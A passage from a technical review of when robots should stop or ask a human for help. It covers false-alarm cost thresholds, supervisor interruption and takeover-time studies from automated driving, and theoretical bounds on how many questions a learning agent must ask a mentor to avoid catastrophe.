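A correct alarm is of little use if nothing can be done about the problem. To measure what an alarm could have achieved, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (*RESCUE*, 2026) saved a simulated robot's state at regular intervals and restarted it from those points in different ways. They did this 128,340 times with two large robot policies. In some restarts, the policy continued with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. In others, the arm first made a fixed recovery movement, in which it paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and pulled back.

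One of the policies failed in 66 runs on a set of altered tasks. In 14 of these, continuing from at least one saved moment would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Allowing the recovery movement as well raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response was likely to succeed that often from any saved moment. In some other test conditions, the recovery movement made success less likely. A person might have rescued more runs, but the study did not test human help.

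They also calculated when it pays to stop a robot and start the task again. In simplified form, the highest false-alarm rate that is still worthwhile is

f* = p / (1 − p) × S / F

where p is the share of runs that fail, S the average cost saved per failed run, and F the cost of interrupting a run that would have succeeded. If 10 percent of runs fail, stopping a failure early saves 0.2 units and a false alarm costs 1 unit, then f* is 2.2 percent. If only 1 percent of runs fail, f* drops to 0.2 percent.

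In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs before it became worse than never intervening. Conventional measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons favoured using a monitor over never intervening.

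These limits apply to failures that only waste time. If an alarm prevents damage worth 10 units, f* is about 10 percent even when only 1 percent of runs fail. Far more needless requests are therefore justified for a robot carrying glassware than for one stacking blocks, as long as the person who answers can still prevent the accident.

### What newer reviews add

The survey by Celemin and colleagues predates the large policies that many robots now use. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) considers ensembles computationally infeasible for models of that size. It also notes that outsiders rarely have access to the training data, which makes it harder to measure how much a new situation differs from it. The paper recommends methods such as conformal prediction, which developers can add to an existing model.

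It identifies three open problems. Uncertainty estimates must match how often the robot is right, especially in unfamiliar situations. They must also reflect things that matter to the task. In the tests by Keller and colleagues, mild camera noise raised a score without causing failures. Finally, the robot needs a way to decide whether to withdraw, ask a person or explore.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) separates actions that gather information from actions that change the world and may be irreversible. A robot could examine a fragile object again, or ask about it, before grasping it. Looking again takes none of the supervisor's time, and robots that did this first might ask for help less often.

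### Interruptions and slow handovers

Celemin and colleagues warn that people do not react immediately when a robot calls and that excessive questions add to their mental load. ThriftyDAgger's user study gives a rough idea of how much interruptions disrupt other work, because participants played a memory game between requests. Dividing the card pairs they found by the time they had left for the game gives 19.3 pairs per 100 free timesteps with ThriftyDAgger, 16.0 with LazyDAgger and 15.3 with SafeDAgger. In the same amount of free time, people found about a quarter more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them nearly three times as often. But they found only slightly more with LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, even though LazyDAgger had less than half as many interventions, so the number of interruptions cannot be the whole explanation.

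In the later study by Jiang and colleagues, the learned alert system reduced the supervisor's workload as well as the number of alerts. But studies like these are too small to reveal rare lapses. Celemin and colleagues found that user studies with real robots typically have 7 to 15 participants. The ten participants in the ThriftyDAgger study handled about 79 interventions in all. If people made a serious mistake in 1 percent of interventions, nearly half of studies that size would record no serious mistakes.

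A person who watches constantly avoids these interruptions but loses concentration, while someone called away from other work has to start without knowing what is happening. Researchers have timed this kind of start in partly automated cars, where the driver may be doing something else when the car asks them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

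Across 520 cases from the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another 1,143 cases from four car makers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Many drivers needed much longer than the average, so a deadline based on it would leave them too little time. Results improved when drivers had more time than they needed, but worsened when the request came far too early.

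Some cars ask the driver to take over much too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles that drifted out of their lane. One asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. These requests would count as successful warnings in a simple tally because they came before the failure, but they gave drivers only about a fifth of the time drivers take on average to take over.

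Drivers can also react quickly without understanding the situation. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes an experiment in which 15 people took over a simulated car in four successive emergencies. Their takeover times did not fall significantly, but collisions became less common as their awareness of the situation improved. Collisions were partly correlated with awareness, mainly in the last two emergencies, but not with takeover time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites earlier research in which some interfaces made drivers react faster but less well.

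Drivers' awareness during a takeover also depends on what they were doing beforehand. In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*, 20 people were doing other things when a simulated car asked them to take over. They were ready to drive after a 4.5-second transition, and their awareness was lowest when they had been using a phone.

A remote supervisor may need longer than these drivers, who were already at the controls and had only one vehicle to think about. Measures such as ThriftyDAgger's burden formula use an average switching time, which is reasonable for estimating workload, but safety depends more on the slowest responses. If nine handovers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 20, the average is 3.8 seconds, but a robot that can wait only 5 seconds will fail in the tenth.

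### Careless answers after needless alarms

A supervisor who receives eleven needless requests for every needed one may start approving the robot's plans without checking them. The evidence for this in robotics is limited. Liang and colleagues report that drivers can mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

A more sensitive trigger could be less safe if its needless requests make the supervisor careless. Suppose one trigger catches 9 of 10 hazards but makes 100 needless requests, and the supervisor responds properly to 80 percent of its calls. A second trigger catches 8 of the hazards with 10 needless requests, and the supervisor responds properly to 95 percent. The first prevents an average of 7.2 accidents and the second 7.6, but tests without people would favour the first. To find out whether this happens with real robots, researchers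 would have to measure how response quality changes with the rate of needless requests.

### How many questions theory requires

Under strong assumptions, theory can show how many questions are enough to avoid disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in turn. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these, so small risks compound. An agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk 10,000 times has less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of avoiding catastrophe.

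The first proof shows that no method works in general. If the share of situations in which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent never asks for help in most regions, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

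The result becomes positive under further assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. What the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x may lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant.

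Their algorithm gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, and usually acts on one of them. It asks for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. It also asks at random, to find out which candidate policies are wrong. As T grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of situations in which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

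That share may shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

If constants and logarithms are ignored, the bound allows about 100,000 questions in a million situations when n is 1, about 250,000 when n is 2, and about 720,000 when n is 10. With n at 10, the bound would fall to one question per ten situations only after 10^42 situations. These are upper limits, so an agent may need far fewer questions in practice, but they are too loose for planning the staffing of a robot with cameras.

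The fastest-growing term in the bound comes from the random questions. Plaut and colleagues rely on these questions in their algorithm for the same reason that ConformalDAgger does, but did not prove that every method needs them.

A robot can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, so a useful guarantee must also cover how well it does its job. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves such a guarantee for settings where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches its mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks for help falls to zero. The agent starts with no prior knowledge, whereas most robots start with demonstrations. The paper leaves the use of such data to future work.

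The bound on lost reward per step shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. After a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 if n is 1 and 0.53 if n is 10.

Real robots often violate the assumptions behind both proofs. Near a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance, a tiny change in position can turn a safe movement into a collision, so the constant L is very large, and the bound on the risk of catastrophe grows in proportion to it. The proofs also assume a fixed mentor, but the person who wiped the whiteboard in the ConformalDAgger experiment changed strategy. Finally, the proofs assume that the agent gets the mentor's answer before it acts. During the blackout, Waymo's cars could ensure this only by stopping at intersections.
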